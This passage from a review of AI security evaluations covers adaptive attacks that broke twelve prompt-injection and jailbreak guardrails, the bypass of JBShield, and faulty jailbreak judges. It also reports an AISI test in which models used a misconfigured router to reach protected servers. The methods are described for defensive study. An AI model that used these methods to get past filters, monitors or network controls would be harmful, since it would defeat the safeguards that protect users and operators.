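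Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve guardrails in a study released in October 2025 and later presented at USENIX Security. Most of the papers that introduced these guardrails had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. Carlini and Tramèr, who had retested image classifiers, also worked on this study.

### Four kinds of guardrail

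Three of the twelve defenses rely on prompting. Spotlighting marks text from outside sources so the model can tell it apart from its instructions. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text so the model doesn't lose track of it. RPO, which is aimed at jailbreaks, uses gradients to find a prompt that makes the model refuse a collection of known attacks.

Another three defenses retrain the model on examples of attacks. StruQ and MetaSecAlign do this for prompt injection, and Circuit Breakers does it for harmful requests.

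Four of the defenses are filters: Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor. A filter is a separate model that reads the text and blocks whatever it classifies as an attack.

The remaining two defenses rely on a secret. Data Sentinel gives a detector model the suspicious text, along with an instruction to ignore it and repeat a secret key. If the detector fails to repeat the key, the text has presumably hijacked it. MELON runs an agent twice, the second time replacing the user's request with a harmless summarizing task. If the agent sends the same email in both runs, for example, the instruction to send it probably came from the outside text.

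### Attacks that learn from failure

Nasr and colleagues used a loop that proposes candidate texts, scores them, selects the best and uses those to write the next batch. In their search attack, one language model rewrites earlier attempts while another grades the target's response from 1 to 10. If the responses were marked only as successes or failures, the search would be random until its first success.

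They also ran the loop with reinforcement learning, which retrained the attacking model as it went. The attacking model got five tries per session, saw the target's output and a score after each, and learned from 32 sessions which approaches worked. They used a gradient attack only against RPO. Over 500 people also carried out the loop by hand in a contest with $20,000 in prizes.

Reinforcement learning attacks succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and every time against StruQ and Circuit Breakers. Against Data Sentinel, they got the model to do the attacker's task about as accurately as an undefended model would.

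For the other eight guardrails, the researchers ran the search attack on 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a simulated workplace where an agent handles messages, files and bookings. AgentDojo comes with a fixed attack text. The table shows the success rates of both attacks and the share of ordinary tasks the Gemini agent still completed.

| Guardrail | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, search | Ordinary tasks completed (Gemini) |
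|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% | 58% |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a guardrail, so a new guardrail tested on that model with that attack would get a perfect score even if it did nothing.

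The table omits MetaSecAlign because it is itself a model. Its designers had reported that the fixed attack succeeded 2% of the time, but the search succeeded 96% of the time. When the researchers added Spotlighting to MetaSecAlign, the fixed attack succeeded 1% of the time, but the search succeeded more than 95% of the time against MetaSecAlign with either Spotlighting or Prompt Sandwiching.

PIGuard was the most resistant filter, limiting the search to a 71% success rate on Gemini. It also cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed by almost half.

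Nasr and colleagues conclude that the two prompting guardrails add no robustness. That fits the Gemini results, but Spotlighting cut the search's success on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%. Luck may explain some of the difference, since they ran the search once per scenario and found that results varied a lot between runs. They expect a bigger search budget would break GPT-5 Mini too.

The twelve guardrails are not a random sample, because the researchers left out those that make an agent settle its plan before it reads any outside text. They excluded these because the attack was guaranteed to fail against them in most of the scenarios.

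### Circuit breakers

Circuit Breakers had already failed a retest in 2024, within weeks of its release. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, built on the unlearning method RMU. Their training brings down

c₁ × max(0, cos(h, h₀)) on harmful answers + c₂ × ‖h − h₀‖ on harmless text,

where h stands for the model's activations, h₀ for the original model's, and c₁ and c₂ are weights that change during training. The cosine is 1 when two sets of activations point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Training therefore turns the activations behind a harmful answer away from their old direction, so that a model that starts such an answer can't continue it coherently. Because this doesn't depend on how the attacker got the answer started, Zou and colleagues expected it to work against attacks they had never seen.

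The reported average success rate over ten tests fell from 76.7% to 9.8% on Mistral 7B and from 38.1% to 3.8% on Llama 3 8B. One of those tests used no attack, and an attacker who could choose among the other nine would still have succeeded 23.3% of the time on Mistral.

One of the nine was an embedding attack. A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before processing it. An embedding attack skips the tokens and adjusts these numbers directly, so it can follow a gradient in small steps, as an attack on an image can. Zou and colleagues put no limit on the size of the changes, yet the attack succeeded only 15.7% of the time on Mistral and 9.6% on Llama.

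Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, found this suspicious. In other domains, attacks that may change a continuous input without limit succeed every time, much as an attacker with ε = 0.5 can always turn a handwritten digit gray. They made three changes:

1. The original attack was very sensitive to the learning rate, so they switched to steps that use only the sign of the gradient.
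2. They started the search from a meaningful sentence instead of a row of x's, which the model had tended to continue with more x's.
3. They had the model write an answer after every five steps, 20 in all, and counted the attack as successful if any of them was harmful.

The first two changes raised the success rate to 57.2% on Mistral and 51.7% on Llama. Adding the third raised it to 100% on both. Schwinn and Geisler hadn't tuned any settings. They also checked 20 answers by hand and found one that the judge had wrongly counted as harmful, though other answers to the same request were real successes.

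The same attack also succeeded every time on three models without circuit breakers. Schwinn and Geisler recommend it as a sanity check, because a low success rate suggests that something is wrong with the test. They call the threat model unrealistically strong for company chatbots, whose users can't insert embeddings, and mostly relevant to published models. Zou and colleagues had described the threat model in nearly the same words.

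The later 100% result from Nasr and colleagues is more worrying because their attack used ordinary text. The attack still needed access to the probabilities the model assigned to certain words, which not every service reveals.

### What a fixed list of attacks can't find

Designers often train guardrails on texts like those in static attack sets, so a good score on those sets may only mean that the guardrail recognizes texts like its training data. Nasr and colleagues note that guardrails that stopped nearly every attack in public tests were often among the easiest to break with new attacks.

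Even without such training, old attacks work much less often when testers move them to a new model. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) measured this using Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as both attackers and targets. When replayed, 62 sequences of inputs that had each beaten one of these models worked again 67% of the time on the same model, but only 12% of the time on the other two. A tester who collected only attacks that had beaten a leading model could therefore report a 12% success rate on the next one, even if the guardrail did nothing to lower it.

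The attacks came from a benchmark of 21 scenarios. In one, a model reviews an expense claim and the attacker writes the justification. In each of 945 contests, the attacker had up to 15 rounds and saw how the target had responded to earlier attempts, but the target started each round with no memory of previous ones.

| Target | Success in the first round | Success within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
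| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

Some increase is inevitable when the attacker gets more tries. Three of the 945 first attempts succeeded. If every later attempt had the same chance, the share of contests won within 15 rounds would be

1 − (1 − 3/945)¹⁵ ≈ 4.7%,

but the attackers won 11.4%. Jain and colleagues also tested the effect of learning directly. On three scenarios, an attacker who could see its earlier attempts won 13 of 36 contests. An attacker with the same 15 tries but no access to the earlier ones won none. A static set removes this advantage entirely.

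The benchmark also gives some support to prompting guardrails. An attacker that kept adapting succeeded 41% of the time across six scenarios, but only 26% after the target was given an extra paragraph telling it to distrust later additions that contradicted the original material. In two scenarios that involved fake claims of authority, successes fell from 23 in 90 contests to none. The paragraph made no difference in a scenario where the attacker wanted a stored password.

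### Why the field slipped back

By 2020, nearly all designers of image-classifier defenses were at least trying an adaptive attack. Nasr and colleagues say that evaluations of language-model defenses are now worse than those of image defenses were a decade ago.

One explanation for weak guardrail tests is the lack of a good automated attack on text. Designers of image defenses could run a serious test with little compute by using the model's gradients to find attacks, but similar attacks on text are slow and unreliable. Designers of guardrails therefore either reused lists of old attacks or ran a standard attack program with little compute and without adapting it to their guardrail.

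Rando and colleagues add that the problem became less clear. An attacker on an image classifier may change each pixel by up to a stated amount, while an attacker on a chatbot may write anything. Companies also update their models without notice, so a tester may be unable to repeat an earlier result. The researchers acknowledge the more hopeful interpretation that progress looks slower because the field moved from a toy problem to a real one. They say newer models may also be harder to attack on average, but most still give harmful answers under attack.

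Some benchmark designers still choose static attacks on purpose. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a test of prompt-injection filters, assumes an attacker who gets no feedback and never adapts. *AgentSecBench* (2026) also excludes attackers who adapt over several turns, arguing for fixed attacks because a comparison is meaningless if one defense faces a stronger attack than another. That concern is fair, but a fixed list favors guardrails trained on similar attacks. Testers could instead test every guardrail against an attacker with the same budget.

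### How strong should the attacker be?

Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with a lot of computing power, and they give the search access to each filter's confidence score. A criminal who plants text in a web page has much less computing power and information about the filters. The guardrails might therefore be more useful in practice than the results suggest.

The researchers reply to the objection about computing power that they wanted to know whether the guardrails work, not how much computing it takes to break them. They accept that a defense can rely on attacks needing too much computing, as encryption does, but breaking good encryption would take more than anyone has. They don't consider a defense secure if a cluster of rented processors can break it in a day.

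The paper's own data suggest that few attackers would find the search attack too expensive. It was allowed 800 queries per scenario, but in the scenarios where it succeeded, the median number it needed was between 13 and 110, depending on the model and guardrail.

The objection about feedback is stronger. An attacker could get confidence scores from Protect AI, PromptGuard and PIGuard by running his own copy of the filter, since only Model Armor is proprietary. But he would have to know which filter his target uses.

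In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested an attacker who knows nothing about the filter and learns only how often an injection worked. Someone trying to divert payments, for example, can count the payments that arrive. With a small number of tries, this attacker raised the success rate against PIGuard on GPT-4o mini from 0%, the rate for fixed attacks, to 28.0%. The models and tasks differ from those in the earlier study, so the gap between 28% and 71% can't all be attributed to feedback.

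Knowing a defense's design helps the attacker. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded against MELON 76% of the time when the attacking model had no description of how MELON works. The success rate rose to 95% when Nasr and colleagues described the mechanism to the attacking model, which then wrote injections that behave differently in MELON's two runs.

Measured robustness also depends on how many tries the attacker gets, even for the strongest recent models. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the most robust model, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker had 150 queries but only 66% at the maximum budget. A company that locks out suspicious users after a few attempts could reasonably claim the higher figure if it stated the limit, though an attacker with many accounts might get around that limit.

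Memory can also help the defender. When Jain and colleagues let the target remember earlier rounds, attack success on three scenarios fell from 57% to 31%. This protects only against attackers who stay in one conversation, not against those who plant text in many separate emails.

Well-informed attackers with good feedback achieved the success rates above 90%, and many real attackers would do worse. They would still succeed more often than the near-zero rates in the original papers suggest, because most of those rates came from attackers who didn't adapt.

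### People against programs

Nasr and colleagues could compare the automated search with human testers on 29 combinations of scenario, model and guardrail. The search succeeded on 69% of them. For each combination, at least one human tester succeeded, so the researchers recommend human testing alongside automated attacks.

The contest was lopsided because hundreds of people competed against a single run of a search program. Only three people tried all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, about two more of the 29 than the search program, which outperformed the other two people.

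The share of human attempts that succeed is even harder to interpret. In one scenario, 9.3% of attempts on Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded without a guardrail and 23.8% succeeded with PromptGuard in place. This is probably because the people who made the attempts differed in skill and effort, not because the filter helped them.

Automated attackers have since outperformed people in at least one comparison. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe an attacking model that OpenAI trained against a changing group of defending models, so it had to find new attacks as the defenders learned to resist its old ones. The researchers tested it on scenarios from a public contest on 13 models, and it found working attacks in far more scenarios than the human contestants had. Even OpenAI's ordinary GPT-5.5 roughly matched the humans when limited to a single attack.

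GPT-Red may have had more information than the contestants. Its threat model often lets it see the probability the target assigned to each token. The contestants worked through a web page and didn't know which model they were attacking, according to *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026). Few outside researchers could build an attacker like GPT-Red, because training it took as much computing as some of OpenAI's largest training runs of this kind.

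Human attackers are still affordable by comparison. *Render Before Reading* (2026) proposes showing outside text to the model as an image. For the paper, seven experts spent 144 hours on attacks, at a cost of about $20,000. They submitted 2,894 attack strategies, and 386 worked on at least one model, so each success cost about $52.

### JBShield, broken and rebuilt

JBShield is a filter that examines a model's activations instead of the text. It computes a "toxic" score, which separates harmful requests from harmless ones, and a "jailbreak" score, which separates disguised requests from openly harmful ones. It flags a prompt only if both scores are high. The JBShield paper reports that no attack succeeded against it in some settings on Llama 3 8B, including an adaptive attack that the paper doesn't describe in detail.

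Because JBShield requires both scores to flag a prompt, an attacker needs to lower only one. Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, adapted GCG, which finds a suffix by swapping tokens. When they only suppressed the model's tendency to refuse, JBShield caught nearly every prompt, and at most 6.1% of the attacks succeeded. They then added a term that lowered the toxic score. In their strongest setting, none of the resulting prompts triggered the filter, and 53.4% drew a harmful answer. JBShield's second part, which changes the model's activations to steer it toward a safe answer, reduced the success rate to 30.7%.

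These percentages leave out requests for which the search produced no suffix. The 53.4% is 47 of 88 suffixes, but the search covered 100 requests, so 47% is the better estimate. A simpler attack that lowered only the toxic score succeeded with 47 of 94 suffixes (50%). The more elaborate attack does break the defense, but it succeeded on no more requests than the simpler one.

Derya and Sunar then built a replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV). It measures how closely the activations align with the model's "refusal direction" at three layers and five token positions, which gives a list of 15 numbers, f. It compares f with the lists for ordinary harmless prompts and for ordinary harmful ones, using the distance

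d = √[(f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)],

where μ is a group's average and Σ describes how its members vary. RTV flags a prompt that is far from both groups, and leaves openly harmful requests for the model to refuse. With a threshold set to flag about 5% of ordinary prompts, it caught all 164 prompts from the attacks on JBShield. It does less well on jailbreaks written in fluent language, catching 58% of those from one common method, compared with JBShield's 77%. Derya and Sunar tested it on only one model.

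The researchers also attacked RTV with full knowledge of how it works. Their best attack succeeded 7% of the time and took 13 times as many steps as the attack on JBShield. They explain that an attacker can't easily suppress refusal while also making a prompt look harmless.

The printed formula for this attack raises a doubt. The simpler of their two versions uses the loss

−cos(r, h) + λ / (d₊² + 0.000001),

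where r is the refusal direction, h the activations and d₊ the distance from the harmless group. The second term is supposed to bring the prompt closer to that group. But if the attack minimizes this loss, as their attack on JBShield does, the term pushes the prompt *away* from it. With λ = 0.1, a prompt at distance 1 adds 0.1 to the loss, while one at distance 3 adds only about 0.01. The version that reached 7% contains the same term.

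This may be only a misprint, and Derya and Sunar had not yet released their code. But of the five values of λ they tried, the smallest worked best, as one would expect if the term were hindering the attack. Reversing the term's sign and rerunning the attack could settle the question.

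## Evaluations that overstate the attack

Papers that propose a new attack have often overstated its success, which makes defenses look weaker than they are. In *A STRONGREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) cite eleven papers for claims of near-100% jailbreak success, and suspect that jailbreak developers exaggerate more often than not. One of the eleven reported that translating prompts into Scots Gaelic had a 43% success rate against GPT-4, and printed the start of an answer that seemed to explain how to make a bomb. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce this and read the full answers, most were empty or incoherent, and the ones about explosives contained nothing anyone could act on.

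Scoring errors like this one can put a reported attack success rate above the defense's true vulnerability.

### Grading answers for usefulness

Many jailbreak papers counted any answer that wasn't a refusal as a success. Souly and colleagues wanted to measure how much an answer would help the attacker. Their judge, StrongREJECT, is a language model with written instructions. It decides whether the answer is a refusal, then rates from 1 to 5 how specific and how convincing it is. After rescaling both ratings so that 1 becomes 0 and 5 becomes 1, the score is

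(1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2,

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. An answer rated 2 for specificity and 4 for convincingness scores (0.25 + 0.75)/2 = 0.5. A check for refusal phrases would give it full marks. It would do the same for a chatbot that gleefully announces it will break the rules and then provides nothing.

The choice of requests can also make a jailbreak look more effective than it is. One older test set asks about getting high on marijuana edibles, which GPT-4 readily explains, so every jailbreak tested on that question appears to succeed. StrongREJECT includes 313 requests that leading models refused. A person with internet access could answer each within an hour, which makes it easier to tell a good answer from a bad one.

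To test the judge, Souly and colleagues paid five people to rate 1,361 answers and took the median rating for each. The answers came from 17 jailbreaks and four models. Few of the jailbreaks worked on the first three models, so the researchers added a fourth, Dolphin, whose makers had trained away its safeguards.

The table compares seven judges with the human ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1. A positive average error means the judge overstated the attacks. The last column shows how well each judge's ranking of the jailbreaks on GPT-3.5 Turbo matched the human ranking, from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical).

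| Judge | Average error | Match with human ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | +0.48 | −0.39 |
| Language model asked whether the answer is a refusal | +0.35 | −0.29 |
| GPT-4 asked how harmful the answer is | +0.21 | 0.16 |
| Judge from the PAIR jailbreak paper | +0.15 | 0.25 |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | −0.16 | −0.10 |
| HarmBench's trained classifier | +0.01 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT | +0.01 | 0.85 |

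The search for refusal phrases exaggerated how well the jailbreaks worked. Worse, it tended to rank them in the wrong order, so a researcher who used it to pick the most dangerous attack would probably have picked a poor one. OpenAI's moderation tool, which flags harmful content in general, understated the jailbreaks' success because it missed most of the harm that people saw.

Souly and colleagues suspected that the jailbreaks that best prevent refusals also make the model less capable. They tested this on Dolphin, which answers harmful requests even without a jailbreak, so refusal can't explain a worse answer under one. They also applied the jailbreaks to 171 harmless exam questions and gave them to GPT-4o. In both experiments, the jailbreaks that best prevented refusals tended to make the answers worse.

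The models were still vulnerable to jailbreaks. The best single jailbreak of the 37 in the main test scored 0.74 on GPT-4o, and an attacker who could pick the best one for each request would have scored 0.95. The 0.95 is less reliable than the 0.74 because taking the highest of 37 scores favors answers that the judge, StrongREJECT, scored too high. However, StrongREJECT gave answers that people considered harmless an average score of only 0.04.

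### How often current judges are wrong

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, September 2026) compared six judges on two sets of answers that people had already labeled. JailbreakQR has 400 answers from four models under five attacks. JailMeter-Eva has 330 answers from GPT-4o mini under eight attacks. It leaves out plain refusals, so its failed attacks are harder to recognize. Mu counted partial successes as successes.

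JADES was the most accurate judge on both sets. It splits a request into smaller questions and grades the answer to each. The table gives the accuracy of JADES and two other judges, and the number of successes each would have reported. The counts are calculated from Mu's percentages and may be off by one or two.

| Judge | Accuracy on JailbreakQR | Successes reported (people found about 211) | Accuracy on JailMeter-Eva | Successes reported (people found 73) |
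|---|---|---|---|---|
| JADES | 92.3% | about 202 | 95.2% | 77 |
| StrongREJECT | 89.5% | about 201 | 93.0% | 80 |
| JailbreakBench | | | 85.5% | 85 |

JADES and StrongREJECT both understated the attacks on the first set, where over half the answers were real successes, and overstated them on the second, where more than three quarters were failures. JADES's error rates barely changed between the two sets. It missed 8% to 10% of real successes and counted 4% to 6% of failures as successes.

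A total can also be close to the truth when many of the individual judgments are wrong. JailbreakBench reported 85 successes when there were really 73, which is only 16% too many, but 30 of the 85 were not successes and it missed 18 that were.

Even JADES is not accurate enough to judge attacks that make many attempts. If its mistakes were independent, its false positive rate of 3.9% on JailMeter-Eva would give it about an even chance of counting at least one of 18 failed attempts as a success. The chance may be lower in real searches, which also produce plain refusals that are easier to judge.

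One of the two datasets comes from JADES and the other from JailMeter, so the labels may reflect each team's idea of success. That doesn't seem to have decided the result, since JADES beat JailMeter on JailMeter's data. Mu also ran every judge except HarmBench on the same language model, so the comparison is between grading methods, and the judges may perform differently as released.

### One experiment, two opposite errors

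In their October 2026 study, Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on three small open models with 50 requests each. Their judges disagreed most about the translation attacks. The researchers measured no error rates, but they read some of the answers. On one of the models, Vicuna, 31 of the 50 final answers to the translated requests only translated the request back into English. The search for refusal phrases had counted these as successful jailbreaks.

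In a second experiment, the researchers sent each request to Llama 2 unchanged, with no jailbreak. None of three judges found a success when each request was sent once. The researchers then sent each request 100 times and counted it as broken if any answer was judged a success. The share of requests counted as broken was 100% when judged by refusal phrases, 80% by a trained classifier and 50% by a language model using StrongREJECT's instructions. Reading the answers by hand gave about 42%, though this was an informal check without fixed criteria.

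If a patient attacker's true success rate is about 42%, the single try understated it by 42 points and the search for refusal phrases overstated it by 58. A tester who corrected only one of these mistakes would still be far from the right figure.

The Vicuna results also show why an attack's success rate should be compared with a no-attack baseline. GCG, the attack that swaps tokens in a suffix, succeeded on 34% of requests according to the language-model judge, but Vicuna answered 24% of them harmfully with no attack.

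Unequal numbers of tries can decide which attack looks best. An attack that rewrites requests scored 64% on Vicuna, while DeepInception, which wraps them in layers of science fiction, scored 32%. But the rewriting attack could generate up to 25 answers per request and DeepInception only one. When each could generate at most five, DeepInception scored 66% and the rewriting attack 16%. The change also cut the rewriting attack from five starting points to one, so the number of tries may not explain the whole reversal.

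### Invisible spaces and impossible inputs

Small details of an attack's code can affect the results as much as the judge does. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025; later a position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning) gives examples of details that make an attack look stronger and others that make it look weaker.

GCG searches for text that makes the model begin its answer with a set phrase such as "Sure, here". Llama 2 begins every answer with an invisible space token. If the tester's phrase leaves out the space, the search must first overcome the model's tendency to produce it. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG on 100 requests both ways. After 250 steps, it had succeeded on 91% with the space and 63% without it. The mistake doesn't show in the output because the software removes the space before displaying the text.

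Evaluations can also overstate an attack by counting token sequences that no user could type. GCG picks tokens directly, but a user types characters, which the software then divides into tokens. Some sequences can never result from typed text because, for example, the software might always merge two neighboring tokens into one, or reserve a token for marking whose turn it is to speak. An attack that relies on such a sequence is useless to anyone typing into a chat window. Beyer and colleagues found that widely used attack programs often fail to filter these sequences out.

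They then measured how much several such choices matter for GCG against Llama 3.1 8B. Each row shows the effect of one change to a reference set-up that uses a strict filter.

| Change | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 77% |
| Usual, looser filter | 78% |
| Unusual characters allowed | 73% |
| Weights rounded to 8 bits | 71% |
| Hugging Face's default chat format | 85% |
| No system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) | 47% |

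The looser filter raised the rate by one point, so impossible inputs had little effect here. Leaving out the system prompt had a much larger effect and made the model look safer.

### How much of this is luck?

Some of the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance. If an attack succeeds on a share p of n requests, the 95% confidence interval extends about

1.96 × √[p(1 − p)/n]

on either side. For the reference rate of 77% on 100 requests, that is 8 points each way, so the interval runs from 69% to 85% and takes in every other rate except 47%. The 28-point effect of the missing space is also too large to blame on chance.

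In an example from Beyer and colleagues, an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 requests, and the confidence interval for its success rate runs from 42% to 58%. Halving the width of that interval takes four times as many requests. Popular test sets have between 100 and 500 requests, and some papers use only 40 or 50 of those. Even if an attack fails on all 50 requests in a test, it might still succeed on up to 7% of similar requests.

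Random error is as likely to help the attack as the defense, but reporting only the best of several results can turn it into a bias. Suppose a team tests five versions of an attack on 50 requests each, and every version has a true success rate of 50%. If the random errors are independent, the best result will be about 58% on average. A team testing five equally good versions of a defense could likewise report an attack success rate of about 42%.

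### A head start in a capability test

Mistakes in setting up the target can also help the attacker. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed one in December 2026, in a test of how well OpenAI's models could attack a computer network. To measure this capability, AISI switched off the safeguards that normally limit such help, so the results don't show whether those safeguards work.

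AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models took over a simulated company network in every completed run, although nobody had planted a way in. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives the counts as 12 of 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra.

AISI had meant the models to start outside the protected part of the network and break into its outer machines first. But a misconfigured router let the models disguise their connections as internal ones, according to AISI's technical report, quoted by Zorz (2026) in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*. The models could then reach protected servers directly, though they still had no login details.

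The models did take over the network, but they started from a partial foothold, which made the task easier than AISI had intended. The results therefore don't show how often the models would have succeeded from outside. The foothold didn't make the task trivial, since an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time on the same network. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version of the evaluation.

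Other conditions also made the attack easier. According to Zorz, nobody was watching the network for intruders, and AISI had turned off some of Windows's security features because they didn't work well in the simulation. But better tools or a bigger budget might have helped the models do more, and AISI describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling". That is a reasonable description of the models' general ability, but their success rate could be lower on the harder task of attacking without a head start.

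### Which way each stage pushes

Errors can occur while the attack searches for an input, while the tester runs that input on the target, or while a judge scores the result.

| Stage | Mistake | Effect on reported attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Wrong target phrase, too few steps or too few tries | Too low |
| Execution | Inputs no user could type | Too high |
| Execution | Extra access for the attacker | Too high |
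| Execution | Faulty copy of the target | Either |
| Scoring | Counting everything except refusals | Too high |
| Scoring | Missing harmful answers | Too low |

Only search mistakes consistently err in one direction. Execution mistakes can make an attack look stronger or weaker, depending on whether the tester accidentally helped or hindered the attacker. In scoring, the loose judges common in jailbreak research inflated attack success rates, but better judges can err either way.

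Scoring can also distort the comparison between a defended model and an undefended one. Beyer and colleagues used two popular judges to score 5.3 million answers from 25 models under ten attacks. StrongREJECT consistently gave lower success rates than HarmBench, but the gap varied by up to 25 points between attacks and 24 points between models. They had no human labels to show which judge was right. They also cite earlier work in which a judge had more false positives on models with circuit breakers than on ordinary models, which would make that defense look weaker than it is. Such errors are one reason it matters that Nasr and colleagues checked attacks by hand in their study of twelve guardrails.

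### Do errors favor the author's product?

A paper by OpenAI researchers gives some support to this idea. According to Beyer and colleagues' reading of a chart, an automated judge rated OpenAI's o1 as resisting 87.5% of jailbreak attempts and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 78.9%. If the two models were equally robust, a gap that large would appear by chance only about 0.4% of the time. Human raters put the figures at 92% and 90%, a gap that would appear by chance 38% of the time. The judge overstated the attacks' success against both models, but by 11.1 points for Claude and only 4.5 for o1, so its errors gave OpenAI's model a clear lead.

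There is no sign that this was deliberate. The OpenAI researchers published the human ratings in an appendix, and Beyer and colleagues consider the paper's overall findings sound because larger internal tests support them.

Overstating attacks can also make defenses look stronger. Souly and colleagues found that papers on both attacks and defenses, including the one that introduced the defense SmoothLLM, used judges that look only for refusals. Suppose an undefended model gives useful harmful answers to 20% of jailbreaks and empty ones to another 70%, and a defense makes it refuse them all. A judge that counts every non-refusal as a success would report that the attack success rate fell from 90% to zero, although the defense prevented useful answers to only 20% of the attacks. SABRE's designers gained a similar advantage from their badly implemented rival.

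Other errors don't favor the people who made them. A jailbreak developer who forgets the invisible space will make his own attack look weaker than it is, and AISI had neither an attack nor a defense to promote. The examples also come largely from critics looking for inflated claims, so they can't show how often authors' mistakes favor themselves. Some self-serving results are close to correct. Souly and colleagues introduced StrongREJECT and reported that it was the most accurate judge in their own comparison. Mu, who had no judge of their own to promote, ranked it second of six on both sets of answers.

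## Defenses whose claims held up

Some defenses have kept all or most of the protection their designers claimed, though those claims tended to be modest or narrow. These cases matter because if skilled attackers could break every defense, even a perfect evaluation would have ended in a break, and we could learn little about the quality of the original testing from the failed retests.

### Adversarial training

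Adversarial training teaches a classifier with adversarial examples made against the network as it currently stands. Each training step has two parts:

1. Run a gradient attack on the current network to find the allowed perturbation that raises the loss most.
2. Adjust the weights so that the network labels the altered images correctly.

The weights change at every step, so old adversarial examples soon stop working and the attack has to start afresh. Training looks for the weights θ that minimize

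average over images of [ max over |δᵢ| ≤ ε of ℓ(x + δ; y; θ) ],

where y is the correct label of image x. The attack finds the inner maximum only approximately, so the method gives no guarantee.

In their 2018 retest, Athalye and colleagues measured 47% accuracy for an adversarially trained network, consistent with its designers' claim. In 2020 Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that many researchers now use as a standard test. It lowered the network's accuracy to about 44%, so the original figure was slightly too high.

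An adversarially trained network is an ordinary classifier, with no rounding, randomness or cleaning step to interfere with the gradient, so standard attacks can be run on it without modification. Its designers had also run all the checks for obfuscated gradients that Athalye and colleagues list.

However, an attacker still fools the network on more than half of the images. The network is also less accurate on unaltered images, at about 87% compared with 95% for an undefended network. Athalye and colleagues add that training against ℓ∞ perturbations gives only limited robustness to other kinds.

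### Certified defenses

A certified defense comes with a proof that no perturbation within a stated limit can change the label of a particular image. One common method, randomized smoothing, makes many copies of the image, adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel, and returns the label the classifier gives most often.

Suppose a share p of all possible noisy copies get the winning label. Changing the image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies, but after a small shift the old and new clouds still overlap heavily, so the vote can't change much. If the attacker moves the image by an ℓ2 distance d, the winning label keeps at least a share

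Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The label is safe while this share is above one half, which means for every

d < σΦ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.25 and p = 90%, the guarantee extends to a distance of 0.32. A change of 0.2 could lower the winning share to 68% at worst. The guarantee holds against any attack within that distance, but only for that image and for changes measured by ℓ2 distance. The proof doesn't show that the label was correct, so researchers report certified accuracy, the share of images that are both correctly labeled and certified.

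The noise makes images harder to recognize. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter, who proved this guarantee in 2019, reported ordinary accuracy of about 67% for their smoothed ImageNet classifier, compared with about 76% for a standard network of the same design. They certified 49% of photos against changes of up to 0.5, which is a small distance. Spread evenly over the 150,528 color values of a typical ImageNet input, it changes each by a third of one brightness level. An attacker who changes every value by 8 levels, as the usual ℓ∞ limit allows, moves the image a distance of about 12.

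Certificates and attacks approach the truth from opposite sides:

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack.

A certificate usually understates robustness because the formula allows for the worst possible classifier with the same p, and real classifiers are rarely that bad. Testers also can't try every noisy copy, so they estimate p from a sample and use a cautious lower bound. Testing fewer copies therefore makes the defense look weaker, whereas putting less effort into an attack makes a defense look stronger. If all of 1,000 copies get the same label, testers can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.993, which certifies a distance of 0.62 when σ = 0.25. If all of 100,000 copies agree, the certified distance rises to 0.95.

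A bug in the proof or its code can make a certificate overstate robustness instead of understating it. For example, code that mistakenly used twice the real σ in the formula would double every certified distance. Rounding can also cause errors, because a proof about exact numbers doesn't automatically cover a program that rounds them. An attack that succeeds within the certified distance would expose such a mistake. But defenses are often robust beyond the distance they certify, so attacks may never reveal a bug that exaggerates it slightly.

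### Leaving the knowledge out

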